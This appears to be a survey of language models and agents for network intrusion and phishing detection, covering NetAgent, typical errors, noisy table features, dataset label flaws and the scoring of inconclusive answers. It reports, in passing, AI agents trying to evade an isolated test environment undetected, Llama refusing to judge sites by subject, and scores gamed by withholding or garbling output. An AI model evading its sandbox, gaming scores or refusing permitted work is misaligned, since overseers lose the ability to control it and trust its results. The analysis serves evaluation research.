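Some attacks are visible only across many connections. An infected machine may contact the attacker's server at regular intervals, and each contact, known as a beacon, can look ordinary by itself. In *NetAgent*, Fu, Song and Gao (2026) gave five major language models 1,000 beacon connections from a banking trojan. The models each identified at most three, and they also reported attacks that were not in the data.

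An agent can instead write code that measures the intervals. NetAgent, a system built by Fu and colleagues, uses GPT-5.5 in three roles: deciding what to investigate next, planning the analysis, and writing and running Python code. The code can call 157 tools, drawn from published research, that read captured traffic, calculate measurements and run trained classifiers.

The planner also retrieves written rules about attacks. One rule for detecting hidden cryptocurrency mining is to look for connections that last more than 600 seconds, with small packets and long gaps between them. After each round, the agent reviews the results and either continues or gives a conclusion. If two classifiers disagree, it can check their answers against the rules and the traffic statistics.

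This table gives the results on UNSW-NB15.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| NetAgent | 0.986 |
| nPrint, which automates the training of classifiers | 0.981 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.972 |
| Random forest | 0.966 |
| TrafficLLM, a language model fine-tuned on traffic | 0.744 |
| Plain agent with GPT-5.5 and the same tools | 0.719 |

An agent with a current model can slightly outperform boosted trees on this dataset. Access to tools alone was not enough. The plain agent usually called at most three tools, collected basic statistics and then answered, and its F1 was 27 points lower than NetAgent's with the same language model.

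NetAgent's success also depends on conventional classifiers and expert knowledge. In a test on web attacks, removing the written attack rules lowered F1 by 5 points when the agent could still use trained classifiers, and by 69 points when it could not. Fu and colleagues say NetAgent works without task-specific training, but that applies to the language model and not to every tool it uses.

The strength of the language model still matters. Replacing GPT-5.5 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large open model, made almost no difference on web attacks, but with Qwen3.5-9B in all three roles, F1 fell from nearly 1.00 to 0.77. The small model did well at writing code, because the system could detect and repair failed programs, but it was much worse at planning and weighing the results.

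NetAgent is too slow to check traffic as it arrives, so it suits an analyst who has captured traffic and a question about it. If NetAgent finds an attack, it can write a detection rule for faster software to apply.

### Typical errors

The crudest error is giving every flow the same label. It mostly affects small models that are given no examples. In the test by Islam and Dina, Qwen2.5 without rules was right on 10.6% of the flows in the ten-class dataset, and its other scores are close to what it would get by naming the same class every time. This error is also the easiest to detect, by counting how often the model gives each answer.

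Even a model that distinguishes between flows may raise false alarms on rare but harmless traffic. In the UNSW-NB15 study, false alarms typically came from short connections with an uncommon service or state and most of the traffic in one direction. The start of an ordinary exchange over UDP, a protocol that sends packets without first setting up a connection, can look like this. The flags make the problem worse because the same harmless event may set off several of them.

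A model can also flag routine traffic as suspicious when it has no information about what is normal on a particular network. *Network-Level Guardrails against Supply-Chain Vulnerabilities in Agentic Systems* (2026) tested leading language models on the network activity of software tools used by AI agents. Each model labelled 23% to 28% of the harmless tools as scanning the network. These false alarms came from ARP, the protocol that machines use to find each other's hardware addresses on a local network. Ordinary ARP requests resemble an attacker's search for targets.

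Factual mistakes can also make a model more likely to call a flow malicious. Houssel and colleagues found that Llama 3 confused protocol number 139 with port 139, which is a separate field in the record. It also treated a port value of 0 as a sign of malicious traffic, although some protocols do not use ports. The verdict in that case was correct, so an analyst who checked only the label would have missed the faulty reasoning.

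Language models tend to miss attacks in which no single value stands out. Before Rehman and colleagues applied a threshold, their models often missed attacks with moderate values and few active flags. The SSH connection at the start of this section would be difficult to judge, because all six flags are "no" whether or not the password is stolen. Llama 3 missed an attack because its small packets and few retransmissions resembled normal web traffic. Houssel and colleagues observed that the model treated suspicious values as separate clues and struggled to combine them into the pattern of a known attack. Boosted trees, by contrast, can add up several weak signals.

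Newer models still miss quiet attacks. In the *Jev-IDS* test, the hardest category included attacks in which an outsider gains access to a machine over the network. With labelled examples, Gemini 3.6 Flash caught at most 7% of the unseen types in this category and Jev caught 15% to 26%, although both caught more than two-thirds of unseen attacks overall.

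## Why accuracy falls on noisy network features

Language models often classify flow records less accurately than boosted trees do. The best-supported explanation is that they are poor at combining information from many columns, although most of the evidence comes from ordinary tables, not network traffic. Missing context and faulty labels also lower accuracy, but they affect every method. The Data61 researchers blamed noisy features for their traffic assistant's results but did not test this explanation.

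"Noisy" can mean several things, so this table separates five possible causes.

| Proposed cause | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|
| The model receives numbers in fragments | Arithmetic and general tables |
| The verdict depends on many weak signals | General tables |
| Irrelevant columns distract the model | Text, images and general tables |
| The model does not know what is normal for this computer or network | Mostly logs from individual computers |
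| Labels are wrong or follow quirks of the test network | Network traffic |

### How irrelevant columns can drown out useful ones

Suppose a detector reads four measurements of each flow. On each measurement, attacks average one standard deviation (the typical spread within a class) higher than harmless flows. The values follow a bell curve, the two classes are equally common, and the measurements vary independently.

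With a cut-off halfway between the two averages, a detector using a single measurement is right 69% of the time. Adding the four measurements together raises this to 84%. The class averages are then four units apart, but the spread grows only to two units because independent variations partly cancel out.

Adding 36 columns unrelated to attacks, at the same weight, leaves the class averages four units apart but raises the spread to 6.3 units, which lowers accuracy to about 62%.

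| Columns added together | Distance between class averages | Spread | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 informative | 1 | 1 | 69% |
| 4 informative | 4 | 2 | 84% |
| 4 informative and 12 irrelevant | 4 | 4 | 69% |
| 4 informative and 36 irrelevant | 4 | 6.3 | 62% |

With *k* informative and *m* irrelevant columns, accuracy is Φ(*k* / (2√(*k* + *m*))), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies less than *z* standard deviations above its centre. Adding twelve irrelevant columns to four informative ones lowers accuracy to what one informative column would give alone.

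A classifier that has learned the right weights ignores the 36 irrelevant columns and stays at 84%. It needs labelled flows to learn those weights, and a zero-shot prompt contains none. The example only illustrates the problem, because a language model does not simply add up columns with fixed weights.

### Numbers split into tokens

A language model receives a number as one or more tokens, not as a quantity. Tokens are words or fragments of words and numbers, which software chooses by how often they occur in ordinary text. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of 9.11 and 9.9. Their last tokens are often 11 and 9, so a model may wrongly conclude that 9.11 is larger.

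According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), GPT-style models split long numbers into groups of up to three digits, starting from the left. Written without commas, the 2,300 bytes in the earlier SSH record would become 230 and 0. A value ten times as large, 23,000, would become 230 and 00, so it would start with the same token.

Changing how models represent numbers can help with arithmetic. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) describes small models that receive each number as one token. After training, they were nearly perfect at comparing numbers and at single-step calculations. But how a model splits numbers does not fully explain how well it handles them. In *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that split every number into single digits,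 which had improved arithmetic in earlier experiments. It still did consistently badly when the numbers in a calculation had extra formatting.

Tokenization does not seem to be the main cause of errors on tables. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, small tables in which only some rows were labelled. They asked it to predict the missing labels from a single prompt, without tools, and compared it with eight conventional classifiers. Rounding the values to one decimal place instead of eight made no difference. However, rounding does not shorten large whole numbers such as byte counts, so tokenization could still be a problem for those.

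Results on network traffic are stronger evidence. Mehavilla and colleagues fine-tuned small language models that also received numbers as tokens, and the best model came within one percentage point of XGBoost.

### Many weak signals

The number of columns had a much clearer effect. Garnelo and Czarnecki replaced the columns of 11 tables with random mixtures of the originals and varied the number of mixtures in each table. More mixtures preserve more of the original information, so a good classifier should do at least as well on a wider table. All eight conventional classifiers did as well or better as the tables widened, but Claude Opus 4.6 got worse. With about 16 or more columns, it usually did no better than always naming the most common class.

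Accuracy also fell rapidly when artificial two-column tables were expanded to as many as 64 columns, each a mixture of the original two. In principle, any two of the new columns would contain all the information, so the model could have ignored the rest.

Further tests ruled out some simpler explanations. When one column contained the answer, the model found that column among up to 60 others and copied the answer, so it could read a wide table. Asking for fewer predictions at a time did not help.

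Separating the classes until they no longer overlapped did not help the model much either. It got only about 40% of the way from naive guessing to full accuracy, while the conventional classifiers succeeded. This weakens the idea that noise is the main problem.

The standard flow datasets all have more than 40 columns. Llama 3 has difficulty combining suspicious values from a flow, which may reflect the same weakness. In the worked example, a detector that relied on one useful measurement would be right 69% of the time instead of 84%.

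The effect may be weaker on traffic than on these tables, because a random mixture of columns has no meaningful name, while a flow record has fields such as "duration" and "protocol" that let a model use what it learned about networks in training. Gemini 3.6 Flash did far better than guessing on NSL-KDD without any examples. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) reports that the accuracy of four language models fell substantially when researchers hid the column names and the task description.

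The main experiments also used only one language model, and Garnelo works at a company that develops specialised models for tables. An independent test on flow records would make the case much stronger.

Asking the model which columns it used is not a reliable way to find out. Garnelo and Czarnecki asked it to state the rule behind its predictions on 20 two-column tasks. In 14 of the tasks, the stated rule did not match the data, although the predictions were largely right in four of those 14.

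### Irrelevant columns

Irrelevant information can change a language model's answers. In *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025), irrelevant context lowered Llama 3's accuracy from 47.2% to 43.1% but changed 38% of its answers. Mistral's accuracy fell by about three percentage points, and 48% of its answers changed. Most of the changes either replaced one wrong answer with another or offset each other, so accuracy alone doesn't show how unstable the answers were.

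*Numeracy in Large Language Models* describes a 2024 experiment in which adding irrelevant numbers to maths problems lowered some models' accuracy by up to 65%. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant content can help, as it did for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini in *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025). That instruction is harder to follow with a network flow record, because a column that is useless for detecting one attack may be essential for detecting another.

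Distraction can also push answers in one direction. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) tested models on questions about images, with unrelated text added. Accuracy generally fell, and in most settings the models answered "yes" less often. The effect was usually larger when the prompt presented the text as possibly related to the image. A flow prompt presents every column as possible evidence, so by analogy, extra columns might push verdicts towards "attack" or "normal". The experiment did not involve tables, however.

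*Noise-Response Calibration* (2026) found that adding noise to tables measurably changed a language model's accuracy in only 49 of 138 classification tasks, while adding noise to text lowered accuracy on all four datasets. The model may have relied on shortcuts or remembered associations for many of the tables. If it barely used the values, making them noisy would have little effect on its accuracy.

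Models built for tables cope well with irrelevant columns. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) tested TabPFN, a model trained on millions of artificial tables that, like a prompted language model, learns a new task from labelled examples in its input. Its performance stayed high when they increased the number of columns from 4 to 512, with only two of them informative. *LimiX* (2025) reports almost no change in another specialised model's performance after adding up to 90% uninformative columns.

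Extra features also made little difference to a conventional classifier on traffic from internet-connected devices. In *Towards Lightweight IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026), the classifier scored 0.9744 with the 15 most useful features and 0.9747 with all 38, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

None of these experiments gave a prompted model the same flow records with and without irrelevant columns. That would be a simple way to test how much of the drop in accuracy on network traffic comes from distraction.

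### No record of what is normal

Sometimes the flow record lacks the evidence needed to tell whether traffic is malicious, as with the SSH login described earlier, which could have come from a backup script or an attacker.

Sommer and Paxson made a broader version of this argument in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), about machine-learning systems that learn what normal traffic looks like and flag anything unusual. Ordinary traffic varies enormously, so an unusual flow is often harmless. False alarms waste analysts' time, and missed attacks can cause serious damage.

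The most important part of their argument is what they called the semantic gap. A detector can report that a flow is unusual, but network operators need to know what it means and whether to act. El Mahdaouy and colleagues describe this as a gap between the features that software can observe and malicious behaviour. They add that judging each flow separately makes the problem worse, because the evidence of an attack may be spread over several computers and days.

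Some attacks leave clear traces in traffic. *ANT* (2026) tested 13 traffic classifiers on network activity from AI agents carrying out ordinary and abusive tasks. Four of the classifiers caught nearly all the attacks on websites, which involve scanning and sending malicious commands over the network. They caught none of the cases in which an agent wrote malicious code or tried to evade an isolated test environment, because the traffic closely resembled that of normal programming. All 13 classifiers were over 90% accurate, but more than half of them caught fewer than half of the abusive tasks.

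A record of normal behaviour can help a language model interpret ambiguous evidence. In *Know the Normal, Track the Attack*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) examined reports from an earlier system that used a model to explain suspicious activity on computers. The model had mistaken routine monitoring commands for reconnaissance, and a package backup for an attacker gaining higher privileges and lasting access.

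Zheng and colleagues built a system that compares new activity with records of what the computer normally does. On one dataset, a language model found 7 of 16 known signs of an attack from the selected evidence alone, and 14 with the full system. Records of normal interactions between programs, files and network connections produced the largest single improvement, but the system also kept track of earlier findings, so the records do not account for the whole gain. These logs name programs and files, which gives a model much more information than a flow record does.

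Evidence from network traffic is more limited. *eX-NIDS* (2025) gave GPT-4 flows that a detector had already flagged and asked for explanations. Without context, the model focused on minor details such as high port numbers. Its explanations were more accurate when the prompt included relevant context, but the experiment did not test whether context helped the model separate attacks from harmless flows.

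### Labels that are wrong or follow quirks

A model's correct verdict counts as an error if the dataset's label is wrong. When researchers use the attack schedule to label flows, harmless traffic between the computers involved in an attack can be labeled as part of it. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey, reports that this method is prone to mistakes and that some datasets also have incorrect timestamps.

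In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) audited CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and produced corrected versions. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset* reports labeling flaws and warns that faulty packet capture can distort flow measurements. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) still had to remove exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels from the corrected data. No classifier can get every row right if identical rows have different labels.

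In *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Campos (2026) measured the effect of these corrections. Campos repeatedly trained classifiers on all but one group of related attack flows and tested them on the group left out. The best boosted-tree model reached an F1 of 0.596 on the original CIC-IDS2017 and 0.949 on the corrected version. Its recall rose from 47% to 91%.

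Better labels do not explain all of this improvement. The corrected version also rebuilds the flows, and Campos kept only attacks that had succeeded. Together, these changes cut the number of web-attack flows from 2,180 to 104.

Splitting the data at random, as is usual, hides these problems. When Campos split the original rows this way, a random forest reached an F1 of 0.997, partly because flows from the same attack appeared in both training and test data. Exact duplicates can add to this overlap. In *Attribution-Driven Explainable Intrusion Detection with Encoder-Based Large Language Models*, Biswas, Hasan and colleagues (2026) started with 1,188,333 rows from CIC-IDS2017 and had 366,870 left after removing duplicates.

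A trained model can also learn to recognise the test network instead of the attack. Atif and Ali point out that different machines generated the harmless and the malicious traffic in UNSW-NB15. The TTL value depends partly on the sender's operating system, so it can reveal which machine sent a flow.

Campos found a similar clue in CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The classifier recognised cross-site scripting, an attack that hides code in web content, surprisingly well even though flow records do not include that content. It had probably learned to recognise some side effect of how the researchers simulated the attack.

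Fine-tuned language models may take such shortcuts too. Biswas and colleagues estimated how much each feature contributed to the classifications made by RoBERTa and a related model, DeBERTa. RoBERTa identified harmless flows mainly by their destination port, while DeBERTa relied on weaker evidence from many features. Both had macro F1 scores above 0.97, so a possible shortcut could not be detected from the score alone.

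These quirks make it harder to compare boosted trees with prompted models. Boosted trees can learn from thousands of labels that a certain TTL value means "attack" on a particular network. A zero-shot model gets no such labels, so it can't make that connection, even if it is good at recognizing attacks in general. Some of the boosted trees' lead on standard datasets may therefore come from clues that would be useless on other networks. The audits tested only trained classifiers, so they can't show how much of the lead comes from such clues.

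### The September 2026 stress test

Atif and Ali's study shows how much the choice of test network can matter. They trained XGBoost and RoBERTa on versions of UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 that have the same NetFlow fields. Half the flows in each sample were attacks. XGBoost received the field values as numbers, while RoBERTa received them as text with each field's name.

| Training data | Test data | XGBoost F1 | RoBERTa F1 |
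|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | UNSW-NB15 | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.978 | 0.975 |
| UNSW-NB15 | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.812 | 0.658 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | UNSW-NB15 | 0.073 | 0.060 |

After training on UNSW-NB15, XGBoost and RoBERTa both caught 87% of the attacks in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, but RoBERTa flagged 78% of the harmless flows, compared with 27% for XGBoost. Flagging every flow would have given an F1 of 0.667, slightly higher than RoBERTa's.

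Both models missed more than 96% of the attacks when trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and tested on UNSW-NB15. Atif and Ali suggest that models trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 learn to associate attacks with heavy traffic, because many of the attacks in that dataset are floods. Such models would miss the attacks in UNSW-NB15 that generate less traffic. They did not have results for each attack type, so they could not check this explanation.

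They also removed columns that might identify the network instead of the attack, but only for XGBoost, which they trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on both networks.

| Columns removed | Columns left | F1, same network | F1, other network |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTL | 36 | 0.997 | 0.049 |
| TTL and packet lengths | 32 | 0.997 | 0.028 |
| TTL, packet lengths and three TCP fields | 29 | 0.997 | 0.812 |

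The same-network score barely changed across the three versions, so it could not be used to predict that two of them would miss almost every attack elsewhere. Removing more columns did not steadily improve the results. Atif and Ali conclude that clues about the network were spread across many columns.

Their choice of columns also makes the comparison with RoBERTa less fair. They kept the 29-column version because XGBoost did well with it on the other network, then compared the two models on the same columns and network. XGBoost scored only 0.049 with 36 columns, while RoBERTa scored 0.658 with 29. They did not test RoBERTa with 36 columns, where it might also have done badly, and they trained it only once on each dataset. The result is therefore weak evidence that boosted trees generally adapt better to new networks.

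RoBERTa performed better than XGBoost when researchers made attacks look more like normal traffic. On UNSW-NB15, they moved most of the measurements in each attack flow towards the average harmless flow. With those measurements moved halfway, RoBERTa's F1 was 0.945 and XGBoost's was 0.772, with false-alarm rates below 1% for both. A real attacker might not be able to produce such flows, but the test shows that language models do not always perform worse than other models on altered measurements.

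### Which part of the gap is specific to language models

Models trained on tabular data can also perform poorly on new networks, even closely related ones. Campos trained XGBoost on CIC-IDS2017 and tested it on its successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which contains similar attacks. XGBoost caught only 24% of the attacks, while a random forest caught 68%. With the datasets reversed, XGBoost caught 30%, and only about a quarter of the flows it flagged were attacks.

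Some researchers try to make classifiers more adaptable through representation learning, in which software learns a numerical summary of each row before a classifier makes the decision. *Evaluating Tabular Representation Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (Butt, Hotho and Schlör, 2026) tested several such methods and a classifier based on BERT. This table gives F1 scores on three datasets, including CIDDS-001, another collection of partly simulated traffic. TabICL is a specialised table model, and an autoencoder learns to compress a row and reconstruct it.

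| Method | CIDDS-001 | UNSW-NB15 | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-based classifier | 0.864 | 0.834 | 0.883 |
| TabICL with a random forest | 0.883 | 0.700 | 0.850 |
| Autoencoder with a random forest | 0.882 | 0.801 | 0.388 |

The BERT-based classifier was the most consistent of these three, further evidence that this type of model can learn from flow records. Butt and colleagues also reused summaries learned on one network to classify traffic from another. They trained a new classifier on labelled flows from each new network, but results still varied widely between pairs of networks. Atif and Ali's test was harder because it allowed no retraining.

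A team without labelled traffic has to choose between a prompted model and a classifier trained elsewhere. In a test by Houssel and colleagues, GPT-4 barely beat guessing on versions of UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 when given no examples. On the same measure, where guessing scores 50%, Atif and Ali's XGBoost scored 80% when trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, but only 50% when the datasets were swapped. The comparison is rough because the samples and columns differed, and GPT-4 is now old. Even so, the boosted trees' usual lead seems to depend heavily on having labelled flows from a similar network.

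Missing context, faulty labels and unfamiliar networks cause problems for both prompted models and boosted trees, so they cannot explain the whole difference between the two. The part most likely to be specific to language models is their difficulty in learning from a wide table inside a prompt. TabPFN's results suggest that transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, need not have this weakness. TabPFN is also a transformer that learns from examples in its input, but hundreds of irrelevant columns hardly affected it.

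The difference may come from training on tables instead of text. *Robustness is Important* (2025) found that language models' predictions changed with irrelevant details of the data, and that models built for tables were only partly resistant to such details.

Mehavilla et al. and Atif and Ali both found that fine-tuning on labelled flows removes most of the accuracy gap on a familiar network. This suggests that prompted models can read the measurements but have not learned how much weight to give each one.

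## Inconclusive answers and how they are counted

When an email or flow record does not provide enough evidence to classify it, a language model can hedge or decline to answer instead of guessing. Researchers count these inconclusive answers in different ways, which can change which model ranks highest. In the Data61 experiment, the email assistant leads the traffic assistant by 23 percentage points if inconclusive answers count as errors, and by 9 points if they are excluded.

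### Six kinds of inconclusive answer

| Kind | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge, evidence missing | The model has an email's text but no link destinations, and replies that it cannot judge the link | Supplying the missing evidence |
| Hedge, evidence conflicting | The sender's domain passes authentication, but the link leads to an unrelated site | A further check, or a person's decision |
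| Refusal | Llama replies that it cannot assist with a request to judge a website | Another prompt or another model |
| Unreadable output | The software expects a label and receives half a JSON object | A retry, or a fixed output format |
| Input too long | ChatGPT asks the user to start a new conversation instead of reading a log | Splitting the input, or running code on it |
| Unstable verdict | The model answers "phishing" in one run and "legitimate" in the next | Several runs, with a person deciding the split cases |

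Missing and conflicting evidence can be hard to tell apart. Ji and Kim (2025), in *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, gave six language models the address, screenshot and HTML of 19,131 phishing websites and 243 legitimate ones. GPT-4.1 was uncertain about 54 of the legitimate sites. All 54 explanations mentioned insufficient information, and 43 also mentioned a mismatch. Ji and Kim say that some of the mismatches arose because they had simplified the HTML to shorten it. A model given only part of a page may report a contradiction that the full page would resolve.

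In the same test, Llama refused to judge 196 of the phishing sites, about 1%. Of these, 176 involved social media platforms and 47 involved sexually explicit content. The refusals seem to have depended more on a site's subject than on how hard it was to judge, so an analyst can't use them to determine whether a site is dangerous.

A hurried analyst could misread some inconclusive answers as a verdict of "normal". For example, the Data61 traffic assistant wrote in one reply that "we cannot conclusively label this as an intrusion", which Tariq and colleagues cite as uncertain wording.

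Verdicts that change between runs are the easiest inconclusive answers to overlook, because each reply looks conclusive by itself. Kaspersky's researchers found them only because they gave GPT-3.5-turbo the same 200 links twice.

### Logs that were too long for ChatGPT

In *Cybersecurity Applications of Near-Term Large Language Models*, DeCusatis, Tomo and colleagues (2025) asked an early version of ChatGPT to act as a security analyst and ran into its length limit. Their network dataset had more than 555,000 rows and 88 columns. When they gave ChatGPT large logs, it replied, "this conversation is too long, please start another conversation".

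The researchers then split the logs across several prompts, which worked only for small subsets of the data. When ChatGPT did answer, it was often vague, and in most tests it did much worse than a commercial intrusion detection system. It also found only a small fraction of the unauthorised login attempts recorded by a honeypot, a decoy system that exists only to attract attackers.

ChatGPT did better with short inputs. It correctly read a small network scan, noting that port 22 was open and running SSH software. It also recognised a complicated command from the honeypot as potentially malicious.

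The paper appeared in the journal *Electronics* in July 2025, but the model was already old, so its prompt limit is little guide to those of current models. Even a million-token prompt would hold at most about 2% of the dataset, which has about 49 million values that each need at least one token. Agents such as NetAgent avoid this limit by running code on the data and reading only the results.

Software that silently shortens the input can be worse than software that returns an error message, because the model then classifies incomplete evidence and the user may not know it. Ji and Kim name shortened HTML as a main cause of uncertain answers on phishing sites.

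### Three public chatbots and 2,000 emails

A test from March 2026 shows several of these failures on the same emails. In *How Many LLMs Does it Take to Classify a Suspicious Email?*, a research paper for the cybersecurity training organisation SANS, Bartell (2026) compared ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini. Each chatbot received the same prompts and the same 2,000 emails in six runs. People had written all the emails, some legitimate and some suspicious. Bartell used the publicly available chatbots without additional tuning.

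| Chatbot | Emails processed | What it returned |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | All of them | Highly inconsistent scores and categories |
| Copilot | Fewer | Reliable and accurate answers on the emails it judged |
| Gemini | Unstable | Inconsistent, partial or malformed output |

Bartell's abstract describes these differences without percentages, so it is hard to say which chatbot would be most useful. Copilot's good result covers only the emails it judged. If it had judged 1,000 of the 2,000 emails and been right on 95% of those, it would have sorted 950 correctly and made 50 mistakes. A chatbot that judged all 2,000 and was right on 60% would have sorted 1,200 correctly but made 800 mistakes.

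Copilot's accuracy on the full set would probably have been lower if it skipped confusing emails, but not if it stopped at a size limit.

ChatGPT gave a verdict on every email in a single run, but its verdicts were inconsistent between runs, which a test with only one run would have missed. One remedy is to count an email as judged only if several runs agree, which reduces the number of verdicts but makes each one more dependable.

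These were consumer products, so some of the failures may have come from upload limits or other features of the software around the model. A company that sends emails to the same models one at a time through an API could get different results.

### Coverage and accuracy when answering

A model that sometimes gives no verdict can be described by its coverage, the share of items on which it gives one, and its accuracy when answering, the share of those verdicts that are correct. Multiplying the two gives the share of all items the model gets right, which *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) calls total accuracy.

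In the Data61 experiment, coverage was 88% on email (79% correct plus 9% incorrect) and 69% on traffic (56% plus 13%). Accuracy when answering was therefore 79 / 88, or 90%, on email and 56 / 69, or 81%, on traffic.

The gap between the two assistants depends on what happens to the remaining answers.

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Email | Traffic | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
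| Leave them out | 90% | 81% | 9 |
| Give half credit, as for a coin toss | 85% | 72% | 14 |
| Count them as errors | 79% | 56% | 23 |

Leaving inconclusive answers out of the accuracy figure suits an analyst who has a verdict and wants to know how far to trust it, while counting them as errors suits a system that has to act on every item without help. If a person reviews the inconclusive items, the team needs both coverage, to know how many items will need review, and accuracy when answering, to know how many of the others will be wrong.

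Coverage also depends on which replies count as verdicts. Tariq and colleagues coded 12% of the email assistant's replies as inconclusive, which put coverage on email at 88%. Only 49% of the replies used definite wording, so coverage would have been 49% if every tentative reply had counted as inconclusive.

Ji and Kim's results show how much the treatment of inconclusive answers can matter. This table covers the 243 legitimate websites, and its last three columns are calculated from the published counts.

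| Model | Called legitimate | Called phishing | Uncertain | Coverage | Accuracy when answering | Correct out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 165 | 3 | 75 | 69.1% | 98.2% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 182 | 7 | 54 | 77.8% | 96.3% | 74.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 217 | 15 | 11 | 95.5% | 93.5% | 89.3% |
| Llama | 227 | 16 | 0 | 100% | 93.4% | 93.4% |

The two accuracy columns rank the models in opposite orders. Qwen ranks first if uncertain answers are excluded and last if they count as errors. Llama raised the most false alarms of the four but also cleared the most sites.

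A single coverage figure doesn't show whether uncertain answers are more common for malicious or harmless items. GPT-4.1 gave uncertain answers for 5% of the phishing sites and 22% of the legitimate ones. If most of the sites a team checks are legitimate, almost all the uncertain answers will be about legitimate sites.

### How software turns a reply into a score

Researchers often decide how to count inconclusive answers in a few lines of code. Hasan and colleagues left out replies they could not read, while Eilertsen and colleagues counted replies in the wrong format as errors. In the A2C simulation, advice to be cautious earned half a point.

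In *JEV vs. LLMs*, the prompt asked each language model for a line that began with "LABEL". If that line was missing, the software searched the whole reply and took whichever of the words "phishing" and "legitimate" came first. If the reply contained neither word, the software marked it "unknown" and gave it a 50% probability of phishing, and the researchers excluded it from the scored decisions.

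Searching for the first matching word can record an uncertain or negative reply as "phishing", such as "I cannot tell whether this is phishing" or "This does not look like phishing". The effect on the results could be small, since the models may rarely have omitted the label line, but the paper does not report the number of unknown replies. Llama 4 Maverick's reported accuracy of 72.84% does not match any whole number of correct answers out of 1,500, which suggests that at least a few of its replies were left out of the score.

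If a study instead keeps unknown replies at 50%, they affect probability-based scores such as the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for phishing, 0 for legitimate). A 50% answer always has a squared difference of 0.25, while a fully confident answer has 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. A model can therefore improve its Brier score by returning unreadable output on emails that it would otherwise get confidently wrong.

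### Why an error limit needs a coverage figure

A team might try to control mistakes by setting a limit, such as a wrong automatic verdict on no more than 5% of alerts. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, points out that a system can meet any such limit by never answering. The share of all alerts with a wrong verdict is coverage multiplied by the error rate when answering:

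wrong verdicts as a share of all alerts = coverage × error rate when answering

A system that answers on 5% of alerts and is wrong every time still passes a 5% limit. In one of Li's training runs, a boosted-tree classifier met its limit without labelling any alerts. This did not recur when Li retrained the classifier, but the weakness is in the limit and could affect any model.

Li's own system assigns each attack alert to one of four types, such as denial of service or password guessing. It uses alerts with known labels to measure how much support the model usually gives the correct type. For a new alert, it keeps every type with enough support to be plausible at the chosen error limit. If exactly one type remains, the system reports it. Otherwise, the alert goes to an analyst.

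Li tested this with six language models, three intrusion datasets and four error limits. The share of wrong automatic labels stayed within the limit in 65 of 72 configurations (90.3%). On average, the system labelled 83.4% of alerts correctly without an analyst, so it did not keep errors down by leaving most alerts unlabelled. The method assumes that new alerts resemble the labelled ones. The results on unfamiliar networks in the previous section give good reason to doubt this. The method also sorts only known attacks and does not decide whether traffic is an attack.

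Broader labels can also hide errors. A system that confuses two types of attack makes no mistake if it only has to answer "attack". Li therefore argues that an error limit means little unless it comes with the share of alerts the system handles and the level of detail that counts as correct.

### When withholding a verdict is right

In 1970, Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the rule for two classes. Suppose that a wrong verdict costs 1, a withheld verdict costs *c*, and *p* is the probability that an item is malicious. Calling the item harmless costs *p* on average, and calling it malicious costs 1 − *p*. The cheapest choice is then:

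- answer "harmless" if *p* is below *c*;
- answer "malicious" if *p* is above 1 − *c*;
- withhold the verdict if *p* lies between them.

With *c* = 0.2, the classifier answers only when it is more than 80% sure. If *c* is 0.5 or more, withholding an answer never lowers the average penalty, because a coin toss has an average penalty of only 0.5.

Security teams need to give each kind of error its own cost, since a missed attack usually does more harm than a false alarm. Let a miss cost *M*, a false alarm *F* and a review by a person *R*, and let *p* be the probability that an item is an attack. Closing the item costs *pM* on average, flagging it (acting on it without a review, for example by quarantining an email) costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average, and reviewing it always costs *R*. Closing is cheaper than reviewing when *p* is below *R*/*M*, and flagging is cheaper than reviewing when *p* is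 above 1 − *R*/*F*.

If a miss carries a loss of 100, a false alarm 5 and a review 1, the limits are 1/100, or 1%, and 1 − 1/5, or 80%. The team should close items below 1%, flag items above 80%, and send the rest to a person.

| Probability of attack | Average cost of closing | Average cost of flagging | Cost of review | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.50 | 4.98 | 1 | Close |
| 10% | 10.00 | 4.50 | 1 | Review |
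| 50% | 50.00 | 2.50 | 1 | Review |
| 90% | 90.00 | 0.50 | 1 | Flag |

An item with a 10% chance of being an attack is probably harmless, but closing it would risk the most harm. For such an email, the answer "probably legitimate, but I can't rule out phishing" is useful if someone follows it up.

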